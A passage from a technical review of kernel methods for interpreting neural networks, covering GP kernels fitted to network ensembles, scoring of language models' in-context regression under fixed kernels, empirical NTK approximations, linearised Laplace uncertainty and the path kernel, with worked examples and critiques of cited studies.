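With several input features, each lengthscale depends on the units of its feature. Li and colleagues divide each lengthscale by its feature's range, and take a result much greater than 1 to mean that the predictions vary little along that feature. Under a Matérn-5/2 kernel, a normalised lengthscale of 3 gives a correlation of 0.92 between the two ends of the range, while one of 0.2 gives a correlation below 0.001.

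But "varies little" means little relative to the amplitude. The typical difference between the function's values at the two ends is $\sqrt{2\theta_0(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. With $\theta_0 = 100$ and a normalised lengthscale of 3, it is about 4.1. With $\theta_0 = 1$ and a normalised lengthscale of 0.2, it is 1.4. So the kernel with the longer lengthscale can describe the functions that change more, and a stationary kernel imitates a steep straight line by combining a long lengthscale with a large amplitude. A long lengthscale can therefore mean that a feature has little or no effect on the networks' outputs, or that its effect is strong but almost linear. Varying the feature while holding the others fixed will show which.

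### Three demonstrations

Li and colleagues tried out these readings on networks whose behaviour they could see in plots or already knew from other work.

#### Samples from the fitted prior

The most direct way to read a kernel is to sample functions from the GP and compare them with the networks' functions. Li and colleagues took ensembles of 50 untrained networks with 16 or 32 hidden layers of 128 units and either ReLU or sine nonlinearities. They set the weight variance to 1.5 and the bias variance to 0.05, and fitted a ten-component spectral mixture kernel to each ensemble. The samples reproduced the periodicity of the sine networks and varied faster for 32 layers than for 16, as the networks did.

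For the ReLU networks, the samples rose and fell as the networks' functions do but lacked their cusp. Replacing the smooth spectral mixture kernel with a rougher one would probably not be enough to fix this. With a single input variable, a ReLU network without biases computes two straight lines that meet at zero, and with small biases the main bend should stay near zero. A stationary kernel treats all positions alike, so any kinks in its samples would be no more likely near zero than elsewhere.

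This comparison was by eye, but a supplementary experiment by Li and colleagues gives a quantitative one for networks with four layers of 16 units. Functions from untrained sine networks had a log marginal likelihood of 182 under the kernel fitted to sine networks and 131 under the kernel fitted to ReLU networks. Functions from ReLU networks had values of 90 under the sine kernel and 148 under the ReLU kernel. Each kernel suits its own family better, so the fitted kernels can be used to distinguish two quite different families. Individual features of a fitted kernel can still be wrong, as the missing cusp shows.

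#### Spectral bias

Nasim Rahaman and colleagues showed in 2019 that deep ReLU networks learn the low frequencies of a target function before the high ones, a tendency called spectral bias. They used the Fourier spectrum of the networks' outputs. Li and colleagues tested whether a fitted kernel would also show this bias. They trained 20 networks with 6 hidden layers of 256 ReLU units on 20 target functions, each a sum of sine waves with random phases and frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. At several points during training, they fitted a spectral mixture kernel to the networks' predictions. The kernel contained only low frequencies early in training, and both low and high frequencies later.

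In this experiment it is possible to work out what the kernel should look like. If the sines have equal amplitude, the random phases make the covariance of the targets exactly stationary, and proportional to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{10}\cos(2\pi\cdot 5j\,\tau).$$

Every term repeats at a distance of 0.2, so this kernel has the same period, 0.2, as the kernel of a network that has learned only the slowest wave. The period alone therefore doesn't show whether the network has learned the other nine waves, but the width of the peaks does. The correlation first reaches zero at a distance of 0.05 for the slowest wave alone and at 0.009 for all ten together. The spectral density also shows the difference, with one bump for the slowest wave and ten for all ten.

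Two conditions favoured the method: the inputs lay on an even grid, and the kernel had as many components as the target had frequencies. Nobody could arrange that second condition for an unknown function. On an even grid, a Fourier transform gives the same answer with less work. The experiment is best seen as a positive control, which the method passed.

#### Depth

The third demonstration concerns networks that vary too quickly. David Duvenaud and colleagues proved in 2014 that in a certain class of infinitely wide networks, greater depth produces functions with badly behaved derivatives. Li and colleagues looked for something similar in finite untrained networks with 128 units per layer and between 16 and 512 layers. They fitted a spectral mixture kernel to ensembles of 50 networks at each depth. The covariance dropped sharply towards zero with distance at 256 layers for ReLU networks and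 at 512 for sine networks. Plots of the networks' outputs showed the same rapid variation.

The result is hard to reconcile with the stated weight variance of 1.0 and bias variance of 0.05. Under the usual convention, where the weight variance is divided by the width, the mean squared slope of a ReLU network is multiplied by $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2 = 0.5$ at each layer. After 256 layers the typical slope has shrunk by a factor of about $10^{38}$, while the biases keep the output itself at an ordinary size, so the functions should be flat. For sine units $\chi$ is about 0.8, so they should flatten too, but more slowly. Perhaps Li and colleagues scaled their weights differently, or perhaps they rescaled nearly constant outputs and the rapid variation was rounding error. We can't tell which from the kernel, because it describes only how the outputs vary, not why. It would be worth repeating the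 experiment in higher numerical precision, with the scaling stated, before citing the depths of 256 and 512 as facts about networks.

### Kernels inferred from people

The idea of inferring a kernel from a learner's predictions comes from the study of human learning. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, showed people part of a curve and asked them to continue it. They treated each person's continuation $y_*$ as a draw from a GP posterior given the visible data $y$, and chose the kernel that maximised

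$$\prod_{j=1}^{W} p_\theta\big(y_*^{(j)} \mid y\big),$$

where $W$ is the number of continuations. They suggested that the approach could also reveal properties of other models, including deep networks.

Unlike the objective Li and colleagues use, this one conditions on what the learner has seen. The kernel therefore does not have to explain the features that all learners copied from the same training set, which was one of the difficulties described at the end of the previous section.

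Wilson and colleagues began with a simulation in which they knew the kernel behind the predictions. They drew 20 data points from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, then drew predictions from a GP with a different kernel, a two-component spectral mixture. A five-component kernel fitted to a single set of predictions recovered the high-frequency part of the prediction kernel but missed the low-frequency part. With several sets, the fit approached the whole prediction kernel. It did not move towards the data kernel, which matters because the aim is to describe the learner.

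The kernel was fitted to individual responses rather than to the average response, which most earlier work had used. The average of many draws from a zero-mean GP is close to zero everywhere, so it no longer shows the covariance. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of networks loses the covariance in the same way, so a kernel fitted to the mean prediction describes that mean rather than the individual networks.

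The human data also include a case where the wrong kernel produced a wrong parameter. In one experiment the curves came from a kernel with heavy tails, under which distant points remain correlated. A squared exponential kernel fitted to these curves could not represent the long-range correlation, so the optimiser fitted much of the variation as noise. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, had noticed that the fitted variance was 0.5, about half the variance of the data, though 0.5 would not have looked suspicious on its own.

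Another reviewer doubted that a single human kernel exists, because different experiments had produced different kernels. The reply was that people adapt to the data, although some properties persist, such as a tendency to expect heavy tails. A kernel fitted to trained networks similarly depends on the training data, so attributing a property to an architecture requires finding it across several dataset families.

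Wilson and colleagues found another bias, in the marginal likelihood. When they generated data from a GP with a known lengthscale, the best-fitting lengthscale was too long on average. The bias shrinks with more data, but a kernel fitted to only a few networks, or to networks that are nearly copies of each other, will tend to make them look smoother than they are.

### Scoring language models under fixed kernels

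In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to language models to find out what kind of function the models' predictions favor. A language model can perform regression without any change to its weights. The prompt contains some pairs of inputs and outputs as text, followed by a new input, and the model completes the text with a number.

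The study mainly tested three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but also included models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. It drew 200 functions from each of four kernels: the Matérn-1/2 and the squared exponential, each with lengthscales of 1 and 8. The inputs were random points between 0 and 29, and each prompt contained 0 to 49 examples. With enough examples, the Qwen models' average errors came close to those of GP regression on the same data.

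Akata and colleagues compared a fixed list of GPs with different kernels rather than fitting a kernel. For each prompt, they computed each GP's posterior at the new input, given the examples, and recorded the log density it assigned to the language model's answer. For functions of one variable, the answers of all three Qwen models scored highest under the Matérn-1/2 kernel and lowest under the squared exponential, even when the functions came from a squared exponential kernel. The Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern. On its face, this means language models have a prior that favors rough functions.

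They then fine-tuned models on functions from the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 8, using either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the correct answers, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded answers for being close to the truth. Scores generally rose under both methods, and rose more for smoother kernels. After 2,000 steps, the 8-billion model's average log-likelihood under the training kernel on smooth functions had risen from −6,390 to −3,830 with supervised fine-tuning and to −3,990 with GRPO. On rough functions, it fell from −5,030 to −5,980 with supervised fine-tuning but rose to −3,780 with GRPO. Akata and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning biases the models towards smooth functions, and that GRPO does so in a way that generalises better. However, supervised fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion model's score on smooth functions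 from −3,500 to −3,690, although the published table gives the difference as positive.

#### The control

Akata and colleagues tested the method on GPs with known kernels in place of the language models, and it failed. When a GP with a squared exponential kernel predicted functions drawn from a squared exponential kernel, its predictions scored much higher under the Matérn-1/2 kernel than under the squared exponential. A learner whose prior favors smooth functions would therefore appear to favor rough ones, so the raw scores cannot support the conclusion about language models.

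Their explanation is that rough kernels have wider predictive distributions. The log density of an answer $\hat y$ is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(\hat y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the GP's predictive mean and variance. A large $\sigma^2$ costs something in the first term but makes the penalty for a miss much smaller. Akata and colleagues call this variance inflation.

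The effect was much larger than it had to be because the scoring GPs had an output variance of 1, while the functions had an output variance of 0.001, with noise of the same variance. The predictive standard deviations below include noise and are for a lengthscale of 8 and a new input 0.3 away from a single example, which is about the distance to the nearest of 49 random examples.

| Output variance of the scoring GP | Matérn-1/2 | Squared exponential |
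|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (as in the functions) | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 1 (as in the analysis) | 0.27 | 0.058 |

With the matching variance, the two widths are almost the same, and they cannot differ by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$ because the predictive variance always lies between 0.001 and 0.002. With a variance of 1, the rough kernel's distribution is nearly five times as wide. In that case, if both GPs have the same predictive mean, the rough one scores higher whenever the answer is more than about 0.10 from that mean.

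The mismatch may also help explain why the control failed, because the width of the predictive distribution cannot explain it alone. If a GP answers with its posterior mean and the same GP scores the answer, the error is zero and a wider distribution can only score lower. If it answers with random draws from its posterior, no other distribution has a higher expected log density. So the predicting and scoring GPs must have differed in something besides the kernel family, and the output variance is an obvious candidate. Akata and colleagues report no run with matched variances, so their results don't show how much of the preference for rough kernels would remain if the variances matched.

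An average log-likelihood of −6,390 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 113 predictive standard deviations. Since the models' average errors were close to those of GP regression, a few very bad answers probably dominate this figure. Smooth kernels give narrow predictive distributions, which penalise such answers most, so fine-tuning that only made these answers rarer would raise the scores of smooth kernels most, without changing the model's inductive bias. Akata and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores rose under every kernel after fine-tuning, probably because its predictions became less noisy.

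The width of the predictive distribution may also explain another of Akata and colleagues' findings. The best kernel was a Matérn-3/2 for functions of two variables and the squared exponential for three or four, which they read as a preference for smoother functions in higher dimensions. With four variables, the 14-billion model's scores on smooth functions average −0.88 per answer under the Matérn-1/2 and −0.74 under the squared exponential. A Gaussian with variance 1 assigns a log density of −0.92 to any value near zero. In four dimensions the examples are so far apart that the GPs learn little from them, and any predictor that answered with small numbers would score about this much. The smoother kernel has the narrower predictive distribution, so it scores higher when there are no large misses.

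#### The correction and what survives it

To correct for variance inflation, Akata and colleagues assumed that each answer has extra noise of variance $\tau^2$, making the predictive variance $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$. They estimated a single $\tau^2$ from the pooled misses under all the kernels. When $\tau^2$ is much larger than $\sigma^2$, every kernel gives about the same predictive variance, so the comparison favors the GP whose mean is closest to the answers, which is nearer to the original question. But a single $\tau^2$ also has to account for the worst misses, and a large value hides small differences between the means.

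After the correction, the preference for Matérn-1/2 no longer holds in general. For some functions, answers became more likely under smoother kernels. Akata and colleagues say that a preference for shorter lengthscales within the squared exponential family remains. The evidence for this would be stronger if they had also reported applying the correction to the GP predictors and recovering the right kernels.

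Low error on smooth functions would not settle whether a learner expects smooth functions either, because they are easier for almost any learner, including one that expects rough functions. For example, Voudouris, Akata and Schulz (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners*, tested six Llama models on functions from five Matérn kernels and found smaller errors on the smoother ones.

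### Checks on an interpretation

The failed control suggests a test for any claim based on a kernel. The researcher draws functions from a GP with a known kernel, at the same inputs and in the same number as the networks' predictions, and runs the whole analysis on them. The analysis should recover the known kernel. It is best to do this at least twice, once with the kernel that the analysis selected for the networks and once with its main rival. If the analysis selects the same kernel both times, its result for the networks is not evidence for that kernel. The test takes little compute because it requires no network training.

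A spectral mixture fit needs several restarts, and restarts that agree in likelihood but not in frequency are a warning (see the previous section). Readers can notice such a disagreement only if the researcher plots the kernel or spectral density from every run and reports each run's likelihood.

The last check is to repeat the reading with a second class of kernel. If a Matérn and a spectral mixture kernel both imply that correlation halves within 0.05, that is probably a property of the networks, but if only one does, it may come from the form of the kernel. The best alternative is often to compute the covariance directly, without a kernel formula. Wilson and colleagues did this for functions with steps and sawteeth, subtracting the average response and then computing the covariance of the responses at each pair of inputs. For networks, this is the table $S$ of the previous section, computed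 after subtracting the average prediction. This method requires no assumption of stationarity or smoothness, and a variance that grows away from a ReLU network's cusp would be visible along the table's diagonal.

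## Computing a kernel from a trained network's gradients

A fitted kernel requires an ensemble of networks and a kernel formula chosen in advance. A gradient kernel requires only one network and its derivatives. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be a network with one output, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights at which someone wants to study it. After a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the output is approximately

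$$f(x,\theta^*+\delta) \approx f(x,\theta^*) + \phi(x)^\top\delta, \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta)\big|_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\delta$, although it can be highly nonlinear in $x$. If the entries of $\delta$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance $v$, it is a GP with mean $f(x,\theta^*)$ and covariance $v\,K(x,x')$, where

$$K(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$$

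is the gradient kernel. The gradients are features in the sense of kernel ridge regression, with one feature for each weight.

The two-parameter network $f(x) = \theta_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_1 x + 1)$, with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 2$, has parameter gradient $(\theta_2 x,\ \theta_1 x + 1)$ where the unit is active and zero elsewhere. Its output at $x = 1$ is 4. If the target there is 3, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01, should lower the output at any input $x$ by about $0.01\,K(x,1)$.

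| $x$ | Output before | Gradient | $K(x,1)$ | Predicted output after | Actual output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 1.01 | 1.0098 |
| 1 | 4 | (2, 2) | 8 | 3.92 | 3.9204 |
| 2 | 6 | (4, 3) | 14 | 5.86 | 5.8608 |

The step lowers the output more at $x=2$ than at $x=1$, and raises it at $x=-0.5$. No stationary kernel could give this pattern, because a stationary kernel's covariance between two different inputs never exceeds its covariance between an input and itself. With a step thirty times as large, the linear prediction at $x=2$ is 1.8, but the true output is 2.52. The unit also becomes active at $x=-2$, where the output rises to 0.28 although the kernel predicts no change.

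### The choice of checkpoint

The gradients depend on the weights, so every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) has its own kernel. The initial kernel describes how training begins, and the final kernel is the natural choice for explaining a finished network.

For the superconductor network that Kaplan and colleagues studied, regression with the initial kernel had nearly ten times the mean error of regression with the final kernel. The root-mean-square errors were 7.20 kelvin for the network, 7.61 for the final kernel and 31.9 for the initial kernel. The network and the final kernel had root-mean-square errors more than three times their mean errors, so both methods must be badly wrong about a minority of compounds. The main text does not specify the ridge penalty or whether the regression was tested on compounds that the network had not trained on. The final kernel already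 contains information from the network's training labels, so a fair test uses only compounds that were used neither to train the network nor to fit the regression.

The kernel can keep changing until late in training. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, ran kernel regression on all of CIFAR-10 with kernels from several checkpoints. For convolutional networks and wide residual networks, the regression's accuracy kept changing until about 150 passes through the training data, by which time the training error had vanished. An earlier study by Stanislav Fort and colleagues, which used 500 images, had suggested that the kernel settles sooner.

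The initial kernel is worth computing even when only the finished network matters, because a pattern that appears in both the initial and final kernels may come from the architecture and the data encoding rather than from training.

### Networks with many outputs

A classifier with $O$ classes has $O$ outputs, usually the raw scores (logits) from which it computes probabilities. For each pair of inputs, the gradient kernel is then a block of $O \times O$ numbers,

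$$\Theta_{ij}(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f^i(x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f^j(x'),$$

and the Gram matrix for $N$ inputs has $NO$ rows and $NO$ columns. For the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, Mohamadi and colleagues put its size at more than 1.8 terabytes. Keeping one number per pair of images would reduce this to about 18 gigabytes. With a thousand classes, the same reduction would save a factor of a million.

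#### The pseudo-NTK and the trace-NTK

The pseudo-NTK gets one number per pair by adding up the outputs before taking the gradient:

$$K_{\text{pseudo}}(x,x') = \frac{1}{O}\Big(\nabla_\theta \sum_i f^i(x)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\nabla_\theta \sum_j f^j(x')\Big).$$

$K_{\text{pseudo}}$ equals the sum of all the entries in the block, divided by $O$. Regression then treats each class separately with the same kernel, as if the block were $K_{\text{pseudo}}$ times the identity matrix. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that for a fully connected ReLU network at initialisation, the relative error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the width $n$ grows. The error shrinks because the output layer starts with independent random weights for each class, which makes the off-diagonal entries small compared with the diagonal ones.

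The proof does not cover trained networks, and there the off-diagonal entries can be large. If the block for some pair of inputs is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3\\ -3 & 4\end{pmatrix},$$

the pseudo-NTK is 1 although both diagonal entries are 4. Classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss give a further reason for caution. Each training example pushes some scores up and others down by amounts that add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the output layer's weights over the classes, and the summed score remains a random readout of the trained hidden features.

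In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, the matrices of the pseudo-NTK and the full kernel moved apart during training, but the regression predictions from the two kernels converged and were almost identical after 50 epochs. Mohamadi and colleagues found this surprising, but their formula may explain it. The formula adds a correction, computed from the errors on the training data, to the network's own output. If they took that output from the same checkpoint as the kernel, a network that had fitted its training data would need almost no correction, and any two kernels would give nearly the same predictions. The agreement would then be weak evidence that the pseudo-NTK is accurate. Test accuracy is not a good measure of the approximation either, because regression with the pseudo-NTK nearly always had higher test accuracy than regression with the full kernel.

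Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, use the diagonal of the block instead. Their trace-NTK is

$$K_{\text{tr}}(x,x') = \frac{\sum_c \nabla_\theta f^c(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f^c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert\nabla_\theta f^c(x)\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert\nabla_\theta f^c(x')\rVert^2}}.$$

The numerator leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which cancelled most of the diagonal in the example above. The denominator turns the result into a cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical inputs. This normalization stops a few training items with very large gradients from dominating, but it also discards the size of the gradients and therefore any information about which outputs are most sensitive to the weights.

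#### Random projection and computing time

The length of the gradients also adds to the computation, since each has one entry for each of the network's $P$ weights. Engel and colleagues shorten them by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix with $m = 10{,}240$ rows and $P$ columns. On average, random projection preserves inner products up to a constant factor. The typical error of a cosine similarity is at most about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.01, so a similarity of 0.5 stays fairly accurate, but one of 0.005 can't be distinguished from noise. The projected pseudo-NTK has rank at most $m$, so with 50,000 training images its Gram matrix has no inverse and regression needs a ridge penalty.

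Engel and colleagues measured these times on a single A100 GPU. ResNet18 is an image classifier, applied here to CIFAR-10, and BERT-base is a language model, trained here to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Network | Trace-NTK | Projected trace-NTK | Projected pseudo-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT-base | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
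| 21-layer convolutional network | 50 hours | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |

Excluding passes through the network, the number of operations is proportional to $N^2OP$ for the trace-NTK, $ON^2m + ONmP$ for its projected version and $N^2m + NmP$ for the projected pseudo-NTK. The projected trace-NTK therefore requires $O$ times as many operations as the projected pseudo-NTK. The measured times are consistent with this, since it takes about nine times as long for ResNet18, which has ten classes, and about twice as long for BERT-base, which has two.

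These formulas do not explain the much larger gap between the first two columns. When $P$ is much larger than $N$, they predict a speedup of about $N/m$, which is fivefold for CIFAR-10, but the measured speedup for ResNet18 is almost 350-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from the software. The projected versions use an efficient library written for another method, while Engel and colleagues consider their own layer-by-layer calculation of the full trace-NTK suboptimal. The 389 hours is therefore specific to their implementation. Engel and colleagues recommend the projected trace-NTK for networks with few outputs and say the projected pseudo-NTK may be the only feasible choice for networks with many outputs.

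Some questions require only the leading eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, which the Lanczos algorithm can find without storing the matrix. Let $J$ be the matrix of gradients, with one row for each pair of input and output, so that the Gram matrix is $JJ^\top$. The algorithm uses products of the form $J(J^\top u)$, where $u$ is a vector, and standard software can compute these without building $J$. For 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights, $J$ would take up 40,000 gigabytes.

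### The geometry of the trained kernel

Two inputs are close under a gradient kernel if small changes to the weights affect their outputs in similar ways. The squared distance between their gradients is

$$d(x,x')^2 = K(x,x) + K(x',x') - 2K(x,x').$$

#### Families of superconductors

Kaplan and colleagues computed these distances for 16,414 compounds, using a network that received only the proportion of each chemical element in a compound. The distances under the initial kernel largely followed the differences in composition, but under the final kernel, many compounds with very different compositions were close together.

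A two-dimensional map of the compounds captured 92 per cent of the variance in the trained geometry, and a third dimension raised this to 95.3 per cent. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the map into eight groups, which Kaplan and colleagues named by looking at the 200 compounds nearest each centre. Several groups matched known families, including the copper-based superconductors (cuprates), the iron-based ones and compounds that do not superconduct. The boundaries are not sharp. The groups' silhouette scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, where 1 means perfect separation and, by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.5 is weak structure. The low dimension may also be less meaningful than it seems, because the distance formula does not correct for the size of the gradients, so a few directions with very large gradients can account for most of the variance.

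To compare individual compounds, Kaplan and colleagues divided the squared distance by $K(x,x)+K(x',x')$. The nearest neighbours of CeCoIn₅, a superconductor whose electrons behave as if they were very heavy, were mostly the same compound with slightly altered proportions. The next group included YbRh₂Si₂, which shares no element with CeCoIn₅ but has similarly heavy electrons. Nothing in the training labels described this property. The match is only weak evidence that the network learned something specific to heavy electrons, because it is one example picked from a long list of neighbours. A simpler explanation is that the network may have learned only which elements can replace one another, since cerium and ytterbium are both rare earths, and cobalt and rhodium are in the same column of the periodic table.

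Compounds at almost zero distance from a reference compound still differed from it in transition temperature by about 20 kelvin in either direction. This is possible because the kernel compares how outputs respond to changes in the weights, not the outputs themselves.

#### Eigenvectors and learned features

Clustering doesn't show whether the network uses the structure in the kernel. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, therefore began with networks whose workings researchers already understood. She proposes that the leading eigenvectors of the Gram matrix correspond to features the network has learned. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every input in the dataset, so we can compare it with a known property of those inputs.

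The first network learned to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29. It had one hidden layer of 512 units and trained on 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs. It showed grokking: it fitted the training pairs perfectly long before it could solve new ones, then improved rapidly on those. Earlier work had established that such a network solves the task using sines and cosines. It computes them for $a$ and $b$ at 14 frequencies, then uses the results to get the sines and cosines of $a+b$ and $a-b$. This gives four families of 28 functions each, one family for each of $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$.

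Lin found that the eigenvalues fell sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th, matching two families of 56 waves each. The first 56 eigenvectors spanned the waves of $a$ and $b$, and the next 56 spanned the waves of $a+b$ and $a-b$. On a scale where 28 means complete overlap, the first block scored 27.54 for the waves of $a$ and the second scored 26.53 for the waves of $a+b$, while random vectors scored about 1.8.

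The second block is better evidence of learning than the first. The first block was present before training, because the input encoding makes the first layer's part of the kernel zero unless two pairs share a number, and the eigenvectors of a matrix with that symmetry are waves. The second block had little overlap with the waves of $a+b$ at initialisation, and the overlap grew fastest around when grokking began.

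Lin's second network was a small transformer trained on the same task. This kind of network uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed, and in the run she reports there were two. She computed a separate kernel for each layer's weights. The top five eigenvectors of each kernel overlapped almost completely with the waves at those two frequencies, scoring between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4. The output layer scored highest, but its result is not specific to gradients. The derivative of an output with respect to an output weight is the activity of a hidden unit, so that layer's kernel compares hidden activities directly. An ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) of the activities would find much the same directions.

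The third experiment did compare the two methods, using Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. Lin took 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories and computed 25 eigenvectors for each of the model's 18 layers. For each of 14 grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next, she chose the eigenvector that best identified the property on half of the passages, then scored it on the other half. The eigenvector scored higher than the best of an equal number of PCA directions for 13 of the 14 properties. Some margins were small. For the past tense, the scores were 0.957 and 0.951, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin notes that all of this evidence is correlational, because she did not test whether altering a feature found this way changes the model's behaviour.

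### A GP with the network as its mean

Kernel regression on the labels replaces the network's function with a new one, while the linearised Laplace approximation keeps the network's prediction as the mean and uses the gradients only for the variance.

It begins with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior distribution of the weights. Suppose the labels have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the weights have a Gaussian prior of variance $v$, and training has found the most probable weights $\theta^*$. The approximation is centred at $\theta^*$ and has the inverse covariance

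$$\Omega = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^N \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top + \frac{1}{v} I .$$

The first term measures how strongly the training data constrain each direction in weight space. Combining this Gaussian with the linear expansion gives a GP, and Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, write its prediction at a new input as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_*)] = f(x_*,\theta^*), \qquad \mathbb{V}[f(x_*)] = \phi(x_*)^\top\,\Omega^{-1}\phi(x_*),$$

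with $\sigma^2$ added to the variance for a noisy observation. A matrix identity turns the variance into

$$v\Big[K(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top\big(K + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{v}I\big)^{-1}k_*\Big],$$

which is the usual GP posterior variance with kernel $vK$.

In the two-parameter example, let the training inputs be 1 and −0.5, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $v = 1$. The posterior variance is 0.24 at $x=1$, 0.77 at $x=2$ and 19.7 at $x=10$, so uncertainty grows to the right of the data. Kaplan and colleagues measured uncertainty with $K(x,x)$ alone, which is the prior variance, and found that it rose at the boundaries between some groups of compounds. In the two-parameter example, $K(x,x)$ is 8 at $x=1$, even though 1 is a training input.

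Linearising adds an approximation, yet it often gives better predictions than drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the full network with each draw. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) notes that such sampling can shift the mean prediction away from the trained network's output. In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a small network trained on a noisy sine wave. With the full matrix $\Omega$, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was between 0.5 and 1.4 for the linearised network and between 2.1 and 4.4 for sampling, depending on how they set the noise and prior variances. A likely reason is that the Gaussian extends into regions of weight space where the full network fits the data badly. The linearised network avoids this problem because the Gaussian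 is its correct posterior.

#### Failure far from the training data

The linear approximation can be poor far from the training data, and the two-parameter network shows an extreme case. At $x=-2$ the unit is inactive and the gradient is zero, so the GP's variance is zero for any prior and any amount of data, even though no training point supports the predicted output. About 6 per cent of the weights drawn from the same Gaussian would activate the unit there and give a different output. In a large network, some units are usually active at any input, so the variance is rarely zero, but it still depends on which units are active at $\theta^*$. Far from the data, the training points provide no check on whether other plausible weights would activate the same units.

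In *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, David (2025) objects to using a Gaussian. Many different weight settings compute almost the same function, and they form long, curved valleys of low error. A Gaussian centred on one point in such a valley either fails to cover the valley or extends to weights with high error. Raha and colleagues likewise regard the method as describing uncertainty around one solution, not the whole posterior.

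Most implementations make a further approximation, because $\Omega$ has a row and a column for every weight. Raha and colleagues proved that treating only some of the weights as uncertain always underestimates the average variance over inputs like the training data, and that adding weights to the subset can only reduce the shortfall. If only $\theta_2$ is uncertain in the two-parameter example, the variance falls from 0.77 to 0.5 at $x=2$ and from 0.20 to 0.014 at $x=-0.5$. The method in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* keeps only the directions in weight space that the data constrain most. If the gradient at an unfamiliar input points mainly in the other directions, the method will underestimate the variance there, where a warning is most useful.

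One can look for such failures without a full set of alternative networks. In *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) compare the first-order and second-order changes in the network's function along each direction of the posterior. The linear approximation is unreliable where the second-order change is not small relative to the first-order change. They also refit networks to perturbed data to check whether the functions change as the linear theory predicts.

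### The path kernel

All the kernels so far come from a single checkpoint. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived an expression that covers the whole of training. A kernel machine is a model whose output is a weighted sum of the kernel values between the input and the training items, plus a constant. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the output at a rate that depends on the gradient kernel $K_t$ at time $t$ and on $\ell'_i(t)$, the derivative of training item $i$'s loss with respect to its output. Adding up these changes gives

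$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \int_0^T \sum_i \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt .$$

Domingos defined the path kernel as the integral of the gradient kernel over training, and rewrote the result as

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i\,K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i), \qquad K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i) = \int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt .$$

Here $a_i$ is the average of $-\ell'_i(t)$ over training, weighted by $K_t(x,x_i)$. The network need not be infinitely wide, and it may learn features as it trains.

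The weights in that average depend on $x$, however, so the coefficients $a_i$ change from one input to the next. The "constant" also depends on $x$, since it is the initial network's output at $x$. An ordinary kernel machine has the same coefficients for every input. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) notes this dependence and describes the relation between the two classes of model as still under discussion. The average is undefined when the path kernel is zero, which happens if, for example, $K_t(x,x_i)$ is $+1$ for the first half of training and $-1$ for the second. Item $i$ will still have affected the output if its loss derivative was larger in the first half, but multiplying a zero kernel by a finite coefficient cannot reproduce that effect.

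Real training also takes steps of finite size. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, made the result exact for such steps. For each step, they use the training items' gradients from before the step and average the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. In the two-parameter example, the average inner product between the gradients at $x=2$ and $x=1$ is 13.92 instead of 14. The predicted output is then $6 - 0.1392 = 5.8608$, exactly what the network computes. Because every step has its own kernel and coefficients, Bell and colleagues describe the trained model as an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each step.

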